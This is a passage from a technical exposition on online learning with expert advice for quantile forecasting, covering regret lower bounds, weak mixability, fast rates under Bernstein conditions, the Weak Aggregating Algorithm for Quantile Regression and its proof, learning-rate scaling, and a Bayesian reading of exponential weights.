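Rounding off the corner of the pinball loss over a short distance doesn't help. Haussler and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least like √(T ln N) whenever the denominator is zero over a whole interval of forecasts. Both losses are still straight in the middle of the range, so the denominator is zero there. Allowing outcomes between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, since an opponent can choose only 0 and 1.

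### A lower bound from coin tosses

Without mixability, the regret can't stay below a constant. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used randomly chosen outcomes to show that, for the absolute loss |y − γ|, it can't grow very slowly either. Haussler and colleagues extended the argument to other losses.

Let a fair coin decide whether each outcome is 0 or 1, and let each expert toss a fair coin of its own to choose a forecast of 0 or 1. Then:

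1. The learner's expected loss is γ/2 + (1 − γ)/2 = 1/2 in every round, whatever it forecasts, so its expected total is T/2.
2. Each expert is wrong with probability 1/2, independently of the other experts and the other rounds. Its total loss has mean T/2 and standard deviation √T/2.
3. For large T, these totals are approximately normal. The smallest of N independent normal variables is, for large N, about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean, so the luckiest expert has an expected loss of about T/2 − √(T ln N/2).
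4. The learner's expected regret against that expert is therefore about √(T ln N/2). Some sequence of forecasts and outcomes must give at least the average regret, so no learner can guarantee less.

None of these experts has any skill, so the learner's regret comes only from the luck of the best one. Knowing T in advance makes no difference. In long games with many experts, this lower bound matches, to leading order, the upper bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved for the rain game, so their algorithm is close to the best possible.

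For every forecast to have the same expected pinball loss, the outcome has to be 0 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q. That expected loss is q(1 − q). The general result of Haussler and colleagues then gives a lower bound of √(q(1 − q)T ln N/2) on the regret for large N (author's calculation). With only three experts, the luckiest expert's loss is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, which forces a regret of about 9 at q = 0.9 after 5,000 rounds. The WAA guarantees a regret of at most 67 in that case, or 47 with a fixed rate when T is known.

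Much of this gap comes from loose upper bounds. When a loss is not mixable, the AA can still look for a forecast whose loss is at most C(η) m_t(y), for some factor C(η) above 1. Its total loss then satisfies

L_T ≤ C(η) (L_T(i) + (ln N)/η).

Vovk proved that no method can achieve a better trade-off between the two constants in this bound. Kalnishkan (2002), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity*, calculates the smallest possible C(η) for games in which the losses lie on a straight segment. For the pinball loss on [0, 1], this constant is about 1 + η/8 when η is small, whatever the level q. The same factor works for outcomes between 0 and 1 (author's derivation).

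The regret is then at most about (η/8)L_T(i) + (ln N)/η, which depends on the expert's total loss rather than on T. If the best of three experts loses 0.022 per round, or 110 in 5,000 rounds, the best η gives a bound of about 8 (author's calculation). This is consistent with the lower bound of 9, because the coin-tossing experts used for that bound each lose about 450.

Choosing η this way requires a rough estimate of the best expert's total loss in advance. If only T is available, the learner can add an expert that always forecasts q, which never loses more than q(1 − q) in a round. The best expert's total loss is then at most q(1 − q)T, and the bound becomes roughly √(q(1 − q)T ln(N + 1)/2). For large pools this matches the lower bound, and for three experts and 5,000 rounds it is about 18 (author's derivation). Better tuning can reduce the constant considerably, but the worst-case regret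 still grows like √T.

### When regret must grow in proportion to time

Kalnishkan and Vyugin call a loss weakly mixable if some strategy has regret against two experts that grows more slowly than T. For games with finitely many outcomes, they prove that a loss is weakly mixable exactly when its set of superpredictions, restricted to finite losses, is convex before any transformation. The pinball loss meets this condition because its superpredictions form the region above and to the right of a straight segment, which is convex.

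The set of superpredictions is not convex in the simple prediction game, where the only permitted forecasts are 0 and 1 and the loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are superpredictions, but the point halfway between them is not, because no permitted forecast has a loss of at most 1/2 on both outcomes. As with the randomised learner whose draw is visible, an opponent can make the learner wrong in every round. One of the two experts with constant forecasts is wrong in at most half of the rounds, so the regret is at least T/2.

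A learner forecasting a quantile has the same problem if it can choose only between two values. In each round, the opponent again picks the other value, so the learner loses as much as the expert who agreed with it, and the other expert loses nothing. The learner's total loss is therefore the sum of the two experts' totals, and its regret against the better one is at least q(1 − q)T times the distance between the values (author's calculation). For the depot that can send 10 or 20 lorries, at q = 0.9, the regret is at least 0.9 per day on average, however long it keeps forecasting, unless it randomises.

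The general proof follows the same pattern. If the set of superpredictions is not convex, some point between two of them lies outside the set. Multiplying that point's coordinates by a factor 1 + δ (with δ = 1 in the simple prediction game) moves it to the edge of the set. Whatever the learner forecasts, at least one outcome gives it a loss at least as high as the edge point's for that outcome. An opponent who keeps choosing such outcomes makes the learner's total loss at least 1 + δ times a weighted average of the two experts' total losses.

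### When the outcomes are easier than the worst case

The coin-tossing argument relies on an unusual distribution in which forecasts far apart have exactly the same expected loss. This cannot happen if outcomes are random and have a positive density near the quantile. The slope of the expected pinball loss at γ is F(γ) − q, and the derivative of that slope is the density, so the expected loss is curved near the quantile even though the pinball loss itself is piecewise linear.

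Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2016), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, show how a learner can benefit from this. They assume that, given the past, the same expert has the lowest expected loss in every round. Let x be the amount by which another expert's loss exceeds that expert's loss in a given round. The Bernstein condition requires constants B and κ, with κ between 0 and 1, such that

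E[x²] ≤ B (E[x])^κ

for every expert and every round, with expectations taken given the past. An expert that is almost as good as the best on average must then also have almost the same loss in most rounds, so there is little noise to mislead the learner. With bounded losses, κ = 0 always works, and κ = 1 is the strongest case. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) traces the condition to work on classification, where Tsybakov had used a special case of it.

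Under this condition, Koolen and colleagues prove that two algorithms, Squint and MetaGrad, have expected regret of order T^((1 − κ)/(2 − κ)), apart from factors that grow at most logarithmically with T. This is √T for κ = 0 and T^(1/3) for κ = 1/2. For κ = 1, only those factors remain. Neither algorithm requires B or κ as input, and both keep a worst-case bound of about √T.

Squint, the version for separate experts, satisfies the following bound on every sequence:

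R_T(i) ≤ √(V_T(i) K) + K.

Here V_T(i) is the sum over rounds of the squared difference between the learner's loss and expert i's, and K is of order ln N + ln ln T. If κ = 1, then V_T(i) for the best expert is on average at most about B times the regret R. This gives R ≤ √(BRK) + K, so R is at most a constant times (B + 1)K.

Squint avoids choosing a single learning rate by using many at once. *Efficient Online Algorithms for Fast-Rate Regret Bounds Under Sparsity* (Gaillard and Wintenberger, 2018) gives a form that weights each expert by its initial weight times the sum of η exp(ηR_t(i) − η²V_t(i)) over a range of rates η. An expert gains weight by beating the learner, and gains more if it does so steadily.

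The pinball loss satisfies the condition with κ = 1 and B = 2 max(q, 1 − q)²/m if the pool consists of constant forecasts, including the true quantile, and the density is at least m everywhere between them (author's derivation). This is because a forecast at distance d from the quantile has a loss that differs from the quantile's by at most max(q, 1 − q)d, and its expected excess loss is at least md²/2. Koolen and colleagues do a similar calculation for the absolute loss, using a linear approximation to the excess loss. *MetaGrad* (2021) shows that this gives a weaker requirement. Koolen and colleagues also find that with only two possible outcomes, the condition holds with κ = 1 unless both are equally likely, as in the coin-tossing argument.

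A positive density is not strictly necessary. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, require only that the probability of an outcome within a small distance s of the quantile, on each side, is at least b s^(r − 1) for some constants b > 0 and r > 1. If the same constants work for every signal, their result gives κ = min(1, 2/r). They treat a positive probability of hitting the quantile exactly as r = 1. Combined with the rates of Koolen and colleagues, this gives (author's calculation):

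| Outcomes near the quantile | r | κ | Power of T in the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probability of the quantile itself, with F jumping from below q to above q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Density stays above a positive constant | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Density falls to zero in proportion to distance | 3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Density falls to zero in proportion to squared distance | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If outcomes are much sparser near the quantile for some signals than for others, κ can be lower. Steinwart and Christmann also compare every forecast with the true quantile given the signal, so their result applies to a pool only if the pool contains that quantile. Otherwise, two experts may have equal expected losses, one forecasting too high and the other too low. Then E[x] = 0 but E[x²] > 0, so the condition fails for every κ > 0.

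Gaillard and Wintenberger avoid this problem by requiring the expected loss given the past to be curved. This condition can hold even when no single expert is best in every round, and they note that it can hold for quantile regression under regularity conditions. A density of at least m across the whole range of the forecasts is enough for the strongest form of the condition, and the regret, measured in expected losses, is then of order (ln N + ln ln T)/m (author's application of their result). Their algorithm is closely related to Bernstein Online Aggregation, which Wintenberger (2014) introduced in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* and Berrisch and Ziel (2021) adapted to quantile forecasts in *CRPS Learning*.

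## From a few models to every linear quantile regression

The regret bounds for finite pools contain ln N, or ln(1/p_i) when the experts have different initial weights p_i. Both terms are infinite for the pool of all linear formulas x′θ. This pool has one formula for every list of n real coefficients, so N is infinite, and a prior that spreads its weight smoothly over these lists gives each formula zero weight. A mixture can still compete with the whole pool, because formulas with nearly equal coefficients make nearly equal forecasts. If one formula forecasts well, so do the formulas in a small region around it, and the prior gives that region positive weight.

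### Sums become integrals

The WAA's bound also covers an infinite list of experts, as Kalnishkan and Vyugin note, but the linear formulas don't fit into a list, because there are more real numbers than places in it. The learner therefore needs a prior P₀ that assigns weight to regions of coefficients, and integrals take the place of sums. Write ξ_t(θ) for the forecast of the expert with coefficients θ, L_t(θ) for its cumulative loss and η_t = c/√t for the learning rate. The learner forecasts

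γ_t = ∫ ξ_t(θ) exp(−η_t L_{t−1}(θ)) P₀(dθ) / ∫ exp(−η_t L_{t−1}(θ)) P₀(dθ),

where P₀(dθ) stands for the prior weight of a tiny region around θ. This is still a weighted average of the experts' forecasts, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

*Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) analyzes such pools by comparing the Aggregating Algorithm with a predictor that draws one expert at random from the prior before the first round and copies it from then on. If this predictor's total loss is at most ℓ with probability at least p, then the Aggregating Algorithm's total loss is at most a constant times ℓ plus another constant times ln(1/p). When only one of N equally weighted experts does well, p is 1/N, which gives the familiar ln N term. The probability describes only how the learner spreads its initial weight, so the data can still be arbitrary.

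For the pinball loss, the constant in front of ℓ is greater than 1. The WAA reduces it to 1, but its bound includes a term that grows with √T.

### Regret to the best fraction of a pool

The same idea already works in a finite pool. Chernov and Vovk (2010), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, point out that N can be a misleading measure of difficulty. If every expert appears in the pool under several names, N goes up but the learner's task is no harder. They therefore compare the learner with the top fraction ε of the pool. Let L_T^ε be a value such that at least a fraction ε of the experts have total loss at most L_T^ε.

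The last step of the WAA's proof keeps only one expert's term inside a logarithm. Keeping the terms of the whole top fraction instead, with equal initial weights, replaces ln N by ln(1/ε):

L_T − L_T^ε ≤ √T (cL² + (1/c) ln(1/ε)).

Chernov and Vovk give this bound for losses between 0 and 1, where L = 1. It holds for every ε at once, and setting ε = 1/N gives the bound against the best expert. Suppose a pool contains a million models and a thousand of them do about equally well. Then ε is 0.001, and the logarithm is 6.9 instead of 13.8. Chernov and Vovk call 1/ε, here a thousand, the effective number of experts.

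The learner has to fix c without knowing ε, so the bound grows with ln(1/ε) and not with its square root. To avoid this, Chernov and Vovk construct a method that combines the learning rates i/√t for i = 1, 2, 3, … with weights proportional to 1/i². It guarantees

L_T − L_T^ε ≤ 2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T

for every ε and every T. Because of the 7, this improves on the WAA's bound with c = 1 only when there are more than about 590,000 effective experts (author's calculation). An earlier method, NormalHedge, has a similar bound, but it still contains a term in ln² N, which in Chernov and Vovk's view probably rules out infinite pools.

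### The integral lemma

The guarantee for a continuum of experts comes from research on stock control. In *Weak aggregating algorithm for the distribution-free perishable inventory problem*, Levina, Levin and colleagues (2010) consider a seller of perishable goods who must choose a stock level before each selling period. The experts are stocking rules with finitely many parameters that lie in a bounded set. They prove that the WAA's average performance approaches that of the best rule, without any statistical assumption about demand.

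Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan take their main tool from this paper. If no loss exceeds L, the WAA with c = 1 satisfies, for every T,

L_T ≤ √T (−ln ∫ exp(−L_T(θ)/√T) P₀(dθ) + L²).

The seller's problem is equivalent to quantile forecasting (author's derivation). Suppose a newspaper sells for €2 and costs the seller €0.20. The seller misses €1.80 of profit for each copy short of demand and loses €0.20 on each unsold copy. These amounts are twice the pinball losses at q = 0.9, so the best stock level is the 0.9-quantile of demand. In general, q is 1 minus the ratio of cost to price. Levina and colleagues therefore competed with a continuum of quantile forecasters ten years before Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan, who went further by allowing coefficients of any size.

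The proof of the lemma is the WAA's finite-pool proof with integrals for sums. Convexity, the two elementary inequalities and the power inequality all hold for integrals too. The difference comes at the end, where the finite-pool proof keeps one expert's term. A single θ has no weight, so the whole integral has to stay. For any c > 0, the result is (author's derivation)

L_T ≤ √T (−(1/c) ln ∫ exp(−cL_T(θ)/√T) P₀(dθ) + cL²).

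If a region of coefficients has prior weight ε and no expert in it has total loss above ℓ, then the integral is at least ε exp(−cℓ/√T). The learner's total loss is therefore at most ℓ + √T(cL² + (1/c) ln(1/ε)). This is the top-ε bound with prior weight in place of a fraction of the pool.

A larger region has more weight but includes worse experts. The best compromise is a region whose experts lose at most about √T more than the best one, since the learner's regret is already of that order. With a single signal between −1 and 1, moving the coefficient by 1/√T changes the total loss over T rounds by at most √T. The region is therefore about 2/√T wide, and its prior weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With n coefficients the weight shrinks like T^(−n/2), so ln(1/ε) is about (n/2) ln T plus a constant, and the regret is of order √T ln T.

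A finite grid of coefficients with spacing 1/√T would give a similar bound, but the learner would need to know T in advance to choose the spacing, and a limit on the size of the coefficients to decide where the grid ends.

### The theorem

Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan call their method the Weak Aggregating Algorithm for Quantile Regression (WAAQR). Its prior is the Laplace prior, with density

(a/2)^n exp(−a‖θ‖₁), where ‖θ‖₁ = |θ₁| + … + |θ_n| and a > 0.

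Under this prior the coefficients are independent of each other, centred on zero and 1/a in size on average. WAAQR also clips every expert's forecast to the interval [A, B]. A forecast below A becomes A, and a forecast above B becomes B. With c = 1, the weight of the expert θ in round t is then proportional to

exp(−L̃_{t−1}(θ)/√t − a‖θ‖₁),

where L̃ is the cumulative loss of the clipped forecasts. The pseudocode that Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan give uses √(t − 1) instead of √t from the second round on, which raises the bound below by at most (B − A)²/2 in total (author's derivation).

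The simplest case has one coefficient and a signal that is always 1. Let outcomes lie between 0 and 1, with q = 0.9 and a = 1 (author's calculation). Half of the prior weight is on negative coefficients, whose forecasts are clipped to 0, and another 18% is on coefficients above 1, whose forecasts are clipped to 1. The learner's first forecast is 0.316. If the first outcome is 0.7, the weight on forecasts of 0 falls to 42%, the weight on forecasts of 1 rises to 24%, and the second forecast is 0.394. With more coefficients the integrals have no simple formula, so Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan approximate them by random sampling.

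Their theorem concerns the exact integrals. For every T, every sequence of signals, every sequence of outcomes in [A, B] and every θ,

R_T(θ) ≤ √T a‖θ‖₁ + √T (n ln(1 + √T max‖x_t‖∞/a) + (B − A)²).

Here ‖x_t‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of the signal x_t, and X denotes the maximum of ‖x_t‖∞ over the first T rounds. The learner must know A and B to clip the forecasts, but it doesn't need to know T, X or any limit on θ. Increasing a raises the first term and lowers the logarithm.

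### The proof

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed formula, whose coefficients are θ₀, and has five steps.

1. Clip the forecasts. The outcome always lies in [A, B], so clipping can only move a forecast closer to it, and L̃_T(θ) ≤ L_T(θ) for every θ. The learner can therefore mix clipped forecasts and still have a guarantee against the original formulas. Without clipping, the forecasts x′θ would have no limit as θ varied, and neither would the losses.

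2. Bound the loss. Clipped forecasts and their averages stay in [A, B], so no loss exceeds (B − A) max(q, 1 − q), which is less than B − A.

3. Apply the integral lemma. With the Laplace prior it gives

L_T ≤ √T (−ln[(a/2)^n ∫ exp(−L̃_T(θ)/√T − a‖θ‖₁) dθ] + (B − A)²).

4. Compare θ with θ₀. In each round, the forecasts of the two formulas differ by at most X‖θ − θ₀‖₁. The pinball loss never changes faster than the forecast, because its slopes are −q and 1 − q. Over T rounds, therefore,

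L_T(θ) ≤ L_T(θ₀) + TX‖θ − θ₀‖₁.

By the triangle inequality, a‖θ‖₁ is at most a‖θ₀‖₁ + a‖θ − θ₀‖₁. Together with step 1, this means that the exponential in step 3 is at least

exp(−L_T(θ₀)/√T − a‖θ₀‖₁) × exp(−b‖θ − θ₀‖₁), with b = √T X + a.

5. Integrate coordinate by coordinate. The first factor does not depend on θ. The second is a product of n factors exp(−b|θ_i − θ₀,i|), and the integral of each over the real line is 2/b. The prior's factor (a/2)^n turns (2/b)^n into (a/b)^n. Taking minus the logarithm gives

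L_T(θ₀)/√T + a‖θ₀‖₁ + n ln(b/a),

and b/a is 1 + √T X/a. Multiplying by √T and adding the term √T(B − A)² completes the proof.

Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan derive the inequality in step 4 differently, but their derivation has a gap. They sort the rounds by whether the outcome is above or below the forecast of θ, then assume that the forecast of θ₀ is always on the same side of the outcome. When it isn't, and q is not 0.5, their calculation can give θ₀ the wrong slope. The argument from slopes closes the gap without changing the theorem (author's correction).

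### How large the bound is

Take two coefficients with a = 1, ‖θ‖₁ = 1, X = 1 and B − A = 1 (author's calculation):

| Rounds T | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1,123 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,818 | 0.016 |

At 10,000 rounds, the logarithm contributes 923 of the 1,123, and each additional coefficient adds 462. Apart from the (B − A)² term, the bound is the same as for a finite pool of about 28,000 equally weighted experts, also with c = 1.

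These guarantees become useful only after many rounds. A learner that ignores all data and always forecasts qB + (1 − q)A never loses more than q(1 − q)(B − A) in a round, so its regret per round is at most 0.09 for q = 0.9. WAAQR's bound falls below that limit only after about 17,000 rounds, or almost two years of hourly forecasts. At the median, where the limit is 0.25, it takes about 1,400 rounds.

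The regret should be smaller on ordinary data, because step 4 allows for the worst case, in which moving away from θ₀ raises the loss at the same rate in every round. When the outcomes are random with a bounded density and θ₀ gives the true quantile, moving away lowers the loss in some rounds and raises it in others, so the total loss rises only with the square of the distance. Formulas within a distance of order T^(−1/4) of θ₀, rather than T^(−1/2), then have a total loss at most about √T above that of θ₀, which makes the logarithmic term roughly half as large (author's estimate).

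### The learning-rate constant and the unit of measurement

As in a finite pool, the right c depends on the unit of the data. WAAQR fixes c = 1, so changing the unit changes its forecasts as well as its bound. Repeating the proof with the general form of the integral lemma shows what c does (author's derivation):

R_T(θ) ≤ √T ((a/c)‖θ‖₁ + (n/c) ln(1 + c√T X/a) + c(B − A)²).

Suppose a wind farm's output is between 0 and 1 gigawatt, but we measure it in megawatts. The regret, B − A and ‖θ‖₁ all become 1,000 times larger, but (B − A)² becomes a million times larger. So with c = 1, the bound grows much faster than the regret.

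Setting c = 1/(B − A) repairs this. The bound becomes

R_T(θ) ≤ (B − A)√T (a‖θ‖₁ + n ln(1 + √T X/(a(B − A))) + 1),

which scales with the outcomes as long as a changes with the unit too. The constant a describes the likely size of the coefficients, so a learner who goes from gigawatts to megawatts must divide it by 1,000. Rescaling all outcomes to the interval from 0 to 1 and keeping c = 1 has the same effect.

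The next table gives the bound per round for the two-coefficient example at 10,000 rounds, converted back to gigawatts (author's calculation).

| Unit of the data | a | c = 1 | c = 1/(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terawatts | 1,000 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Gigawatts | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Megawatts | 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.11 |

A bound of 10 gigawatts is useless for a farm that produces at most one. If output is measured in terawatts, the losses are so small that the weights barely change. If it is measured in megawatts, the losses are so large that nearly all the weight soon goes to the formulas with the lowest past loss, much as if the learner refitted in every round.

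The problem affects Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan's own test on wind power. They ran WAAQR with c = 1, although they had used c = 0.01 for their finite pool on the same data. The average loss at the median was roughly 140 an hour, which means an average error of about 280, so B − A must be at least that large. With a range of 280 and some 5,000 hours, the term (B − A)²/√T alone exceeds 1,100 per round, about four times the range, and a wider range makes the ratio worse (author's calculation). The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for that test.

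A learner has to choose c and the penalty constant a separately, because changing a cannot reproduce the effect of c. The published version of *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* starts from weights proportional to exp(−cL_{t−1}(θ)/√t − a‖θ‖₁) and replaces them with exp(−L_{t−1}(θ)/√t − (a/c)‖θ‖₁). This divides the exponent by c, so the two versions agree only for c = 1. For other values of c, the same formula has the most weight, but the weight spreads differently around it. With c = 2, a formula that has 100 times another's weight in the first version has only 10 times its weight in the second.

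A better choice of c also reduces the bound. By Hoeffding's lemma, L²/4 can again replace (B − A)², and the pinball loss's steepest slope, max(q, 1 − q), can multiply X inside the logarithm. With these changes, the best c in the two-coefficient example is about 7.8 for q = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, and the bound falls from 0.11 to 0.034 per round. With that c, the learner's guarantee becomes better than the constant forecast's after about 1,200 rounds instead of 17,000 (author's calculation).

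The regret can also be made to grow more slowly with T. The proof requires only that the learning rate never rises, so c may increase slowly from round to round. With the rate √(ln(1 + t)/t)/(B − A), the regret is of order √(T ln T) instead of √T ln T, and the learner still doesn't need to know T (author's derivation).

### Time series

A forecaster may have no signal except the past of the series itself. Koenker and Xiao's quantile autoregression (QAR) predicts the q-quantile of the next outcome by a linear formula in the last p outcomes, with separate coefficients for each level q. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* applies WAAQR to all such formulas at once and calls the result Competitive Quantile Autoregression (CQAR). The signal is

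x_t = (1, y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−p}),

so there are n = p + 1 coefficients, and the average regret per round is at most

(1/√T) (a‖θ‖₁ + (p + 1) ln(1 + √T max(1, B)/a) + (B − A)²).

The paper introduces CQAR under the assumption that the outcomes follow an autoregressive process with random coefficients. The proof doesn't use this assumption, so the bound holds for any series that stays in [A, B]. However, the proof does require the learner to clip the experts' forecasts before averaging them, and the bound covers only learners who do so. The paper's formula for the forecast omits this step.

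The only change to the bound is that max(1, B) replaces X. The signal's entries are 1 and past outcomes, so X is at most max(1, |A|, |B|). This equals max(1, B) only if |A| ≤ max(1, B), that is, if no outcome is too far below zero. The condition holds for quantities that cannot be negative, such as wind power or call volumes. It fails for a series between −5 and 1, where the signal can contain an entry of size 5 but the stated constant is 1.

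It also fails for the paper's application, which models the logarithm of the time between data breaches. In the full data set, these times range from 0.0019 to 59 days, so their natural logarithms range from −6.3 to 4.1. The constant should therefore be 6.3, not 4.1.

The correction makes little difference, because the constant is inside a logarithm. With p = 5, a = 1 and the 636 observations of the test period, it raises the bound by about 0.1 per round. But even without the term for ‖θ‖₁, the corrected bound is about 5.4 per round, while the loss of a constant forecast of qB + (1 − q)A never exceeds 0.93 at q = 0.9 (author's calculation). This series is too short for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, and only CQAR's actual losses can show whether it forecasts well.

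## What the L1 penalty does, and in what sense the mixture is Bayesian

WAAQR needs a prior to spread its weight over infinitely many formulas. The Laplace prior also penalizes large coefficients and makes the weights resemble a Bayesian posterior, the distribution a statistician gets by updating a prior with data. Both effects follow from a general property of exponential weights.

### A trade-off between past loss and distance from the prior

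Suppose a learner can choose any distribution Q over the experts after seeing their total losses L(θ). If it only wants a low average past loss, it puts all its weight on the expert with the lowest total, which amounts to refitting in every round. To avoid this, it can add a charge for moving away from the prior P₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence provides one:

KL(Q‖P₀) = E_Q ln(Q(θ)/P₀(θ)).

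It is zero if Q equals P₀, and it is ln N if Q puts all its weight on one of N equally weighted experts. Van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, define exponential weights as the distribution Q that minimises

E_Q L(θ) + (1/η) KL(Q‖P₀).

To see that this gives the familiar weights, let P\* be the distribution proportional to P₀(θ) exp(−ηL(θ)), and let Z be the sum or integral that normalises it. Substituting the definition of P\* turns the expression above into

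−(1/η) ln Z + (1/η) KL(Q‖P\*).

The first term doesn't depend on Q, and the second is zero only if Q = P\*.

After the three rounds worked by hand earlier, the rate was 0.5 and the experts' total losses were 0.325, 0.085 and 0.065. Equal weights give the expression a value of 0.158, and putting all the weight on the best expert gives 2.262. The learner's actual weights of 0.306, 0.345 and 0.349 give 0.155 (author's calculation).

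The minimum, −(1/η) ln Z, is the exponential average of total losses from the WAA's proof. Any Q therefore gives an upper bound on that average, and a good choice of Q proves WAAQR's theorem in a few lines (author's derivation). Take η = 1/√T and let Q be a Laplace distribution centred on the competitor θ₀, with the constant b = √T X + a in place of a. Then:

- the average loss under Q is at most L_T(θ₀) + nTX/b;
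- the divergence is at most n ln(b/a) − n + a‖θ₀‖₁ + an/b.

Multiplying the divergence by √T and adding the average loss gives L_T(θ₀) + √T(a‖θ₀‖₁ + n ln(b/a)), because the remaining terms cancel. Adding the usual √T(B − A)² then yields the bound in the theorem.

*The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) proves that the KL divergence is the only penalty independent of the loss for which the minimum equals −ln Z for every loss (with η = 1). In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) derive the KL divergence from a different requirement, that two unrelated problems should get the same weights whether they are solved together or separately. They warn that this requirement may be unreasonable for dependent time series. The regret bound doesn't rely on the requirement, so it holds for such series too.

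### The weights as a flattened posterior

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior weight of θ is proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood, the probability density that θ gives to the observed outcomes. The pinball loss corresponds to the asymmetric Laplace density,

f(y | θ) = q(1 − q) exp(−λ(y, x′θ)).

This density falls off exponentially on both sides of x′θ, at different rates, and has probability q at or below x′θ. Yu and Moyeed proposed it as a likelihood for quantile regression, which usually has none unless the statistician assumes a distribution for the errors, as *Bayesian quantile regression with approximate likelihood* (2015) explains.

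With c = 1 and without clipping, WAAQR's weight for θ in round t is proportional to

[f(y₁ | θ) × … × f(y_{t−1} | θ)]^(1/√t) × exp(−a‖θ‖₁).

This is a Laplace prior times an asymmetric Laplace likelihood, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/√t. Statisticians call such a posterior "tempered". The power flattens the likelihood, so 10,000 outcomes count about as much as 100 would in ordinary Bayesian updating.

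McAlinn and Takanashi give a test of whether weights based on a loss are a Bayesian posterior under some model. The integral of exp(−η × loss) over all possible outcomes must be finite and the same for every θ. The pinball loss passes if outcomes can be any real number, because the integral is always 1/(ηq(1 − q)). It fails if outcomes must lie in [0, 1], because the integral then depends on the forecast. At q = 0.9 and η = 1, the integral is 0.66 for a forecast of 0 and 0.95 for a forecast of 1 (author's calculation).

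A Bayesian could therefore obtain WAAQR's weights only by assigning probability to outcomes outside [A, B]. In this example, the likelihood puts at most 8.6% of its probability on [0, 1], although every outcome falls in that interval.

### Where the Bayesian reading stops

WAAQR's guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't depend on the asymmetric Laplace likelihood being true. Zhdanov (2011) notes in *Theory and Applications of Competitive Prediction* that the Bayesian approach considers average loss instead. McAlinn and Takanashi draw a similar distinction between a belief posterior, which expresses what someone thinks is true, and a decision posterior, a rule chosen for its results. WAAQR's weights serve as a decision posterior, and its prior is a starting point with a penalty for moving away from it.

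Bayesian statisticians often use this likelihood without believing it either. Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2018), in *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression*, call it a "working likelihood" and give conditions under which the posterior still converges to the true coefficients at the usual rate, with errors of order 1/√T. It converges to the right values because the expected log-likelihood is highest where the expected pinball loss is lowest. *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) shows that a modified likelihood can lose this property and lead to the wrong quantile for some smooth error distributions, even when its own model has the correct quantile.

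The width of the posterior is less trustworthy. *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2015) proposes a correction for inference when the asymmetric Laplace model may be wrong. When outcomes are random with a positive density near the quantile, the ordinary posterior has a width of order T^(−1/2), whereas WAAQR's weights have a width of order T^(−1/4). After 10,000 rounds the weights are about ten times as wide as the ordinary posterior (author's estimate), so their spread doesn't measure how uncertain the coefficients are.

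The changing power is another departure from Bayesian practice. A Bayesian uses today's posterior as tomorrow's prior. With r = √(t/(t + 1)), WAAQR's weights instead change as follows (author's derivation):

new weight ∝ (old weight)^r × (prior weight)^(1 − r) × exp(−latest loss/√(t + 1)).

WAAQR moves its weights slightly back towards the prior before using the latest outcome. The exponent r is 0.71 after the first round and 0.995 after the hundredth.

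Van der Hoeven and colleagues call this method "lazy", and the shortcut of multiplying the previous weights "greedy". When the rate falls, the regret bound for the greedy method contains the largest divergence between the competitor and the learner's weights in any round. That divergence can be very large if the eventual best expert did badly early on. The lazy method's bound contains only the competitor's divergence from the prior.

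WAAQR also uses its weights differently from someone who believed the model. Its forecast, which Dzhamtyrova and Kalnishkan call a Bayesian mixture, is an average of the quantiles x′θ. Someone who believed the model would average the whole distributions and take the q-quantile of the result. Suppose q = 0.9, η = 1 and two equally weighted formulas forecast 0 and 10. WAAQR forecasts 5, while averaging the distributions gives 8.8 (author's calculation). If the outcome is 0, the forecast of 8.8 has a loss of 0.88, against an average of 0.5 for the two formulas. The WAA's guarantee requires a loss no higher than the formulas' average for every outcome, so it doesn't cover forecasts made by averaging the distributions.

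### The highest-weight formula and the average

Apart from the effect of clipping, the formula with the highest weight in round t minimises

L_{t−1}(θ) + a√t ‖θ‖₁.

This is quantile regression with an L1 penalty. It is closely related to the lasso, which adds the same penalty to least squares. *Convergence analysis of data augmentation algorithms in Bayesian lasso models* (2025) describes the lasso solution as the mode (highest point) of the posterior under a Laplace prior.

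An L1 penalty sets some coefficients exactly to zero. Its slope is a√t on either side of zero, so a coefficient stays at zero unless the slope of the total loss there is steeper. For a useless signal that is randomly 1 or −1, the slope of the loss comes only from noise and has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)t), or 0.3√t at q = 0.9. With a = 1, the penalty's slope is more than three standard deviations, so the coefficient is almost always zero. With a = 0.1, it is zero only about 26% of the time (author's calculation). These probabilities don't change with t, because the penalty's slope and the standard deviation both grow like √t. *L1-Penalized Quantile Regression in High-Dimensional Sparse Models* (2009) includes the same factor √(q(1 − q)) in its penalty.

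WAAQR averages over all θ, and the average isn't sparse. Each coefficient has a continuous distribution, so its average is zero only if its positive and negative values happen to balance. For example, let q = 0.5 and a = 1, with a signal that is always 1 and outcomes in [−1, 1]. Suppose that 55 of the first 99 outcomes are 1 and the other 44 are −1. The forecasts for round 100 are then (author's calculation):

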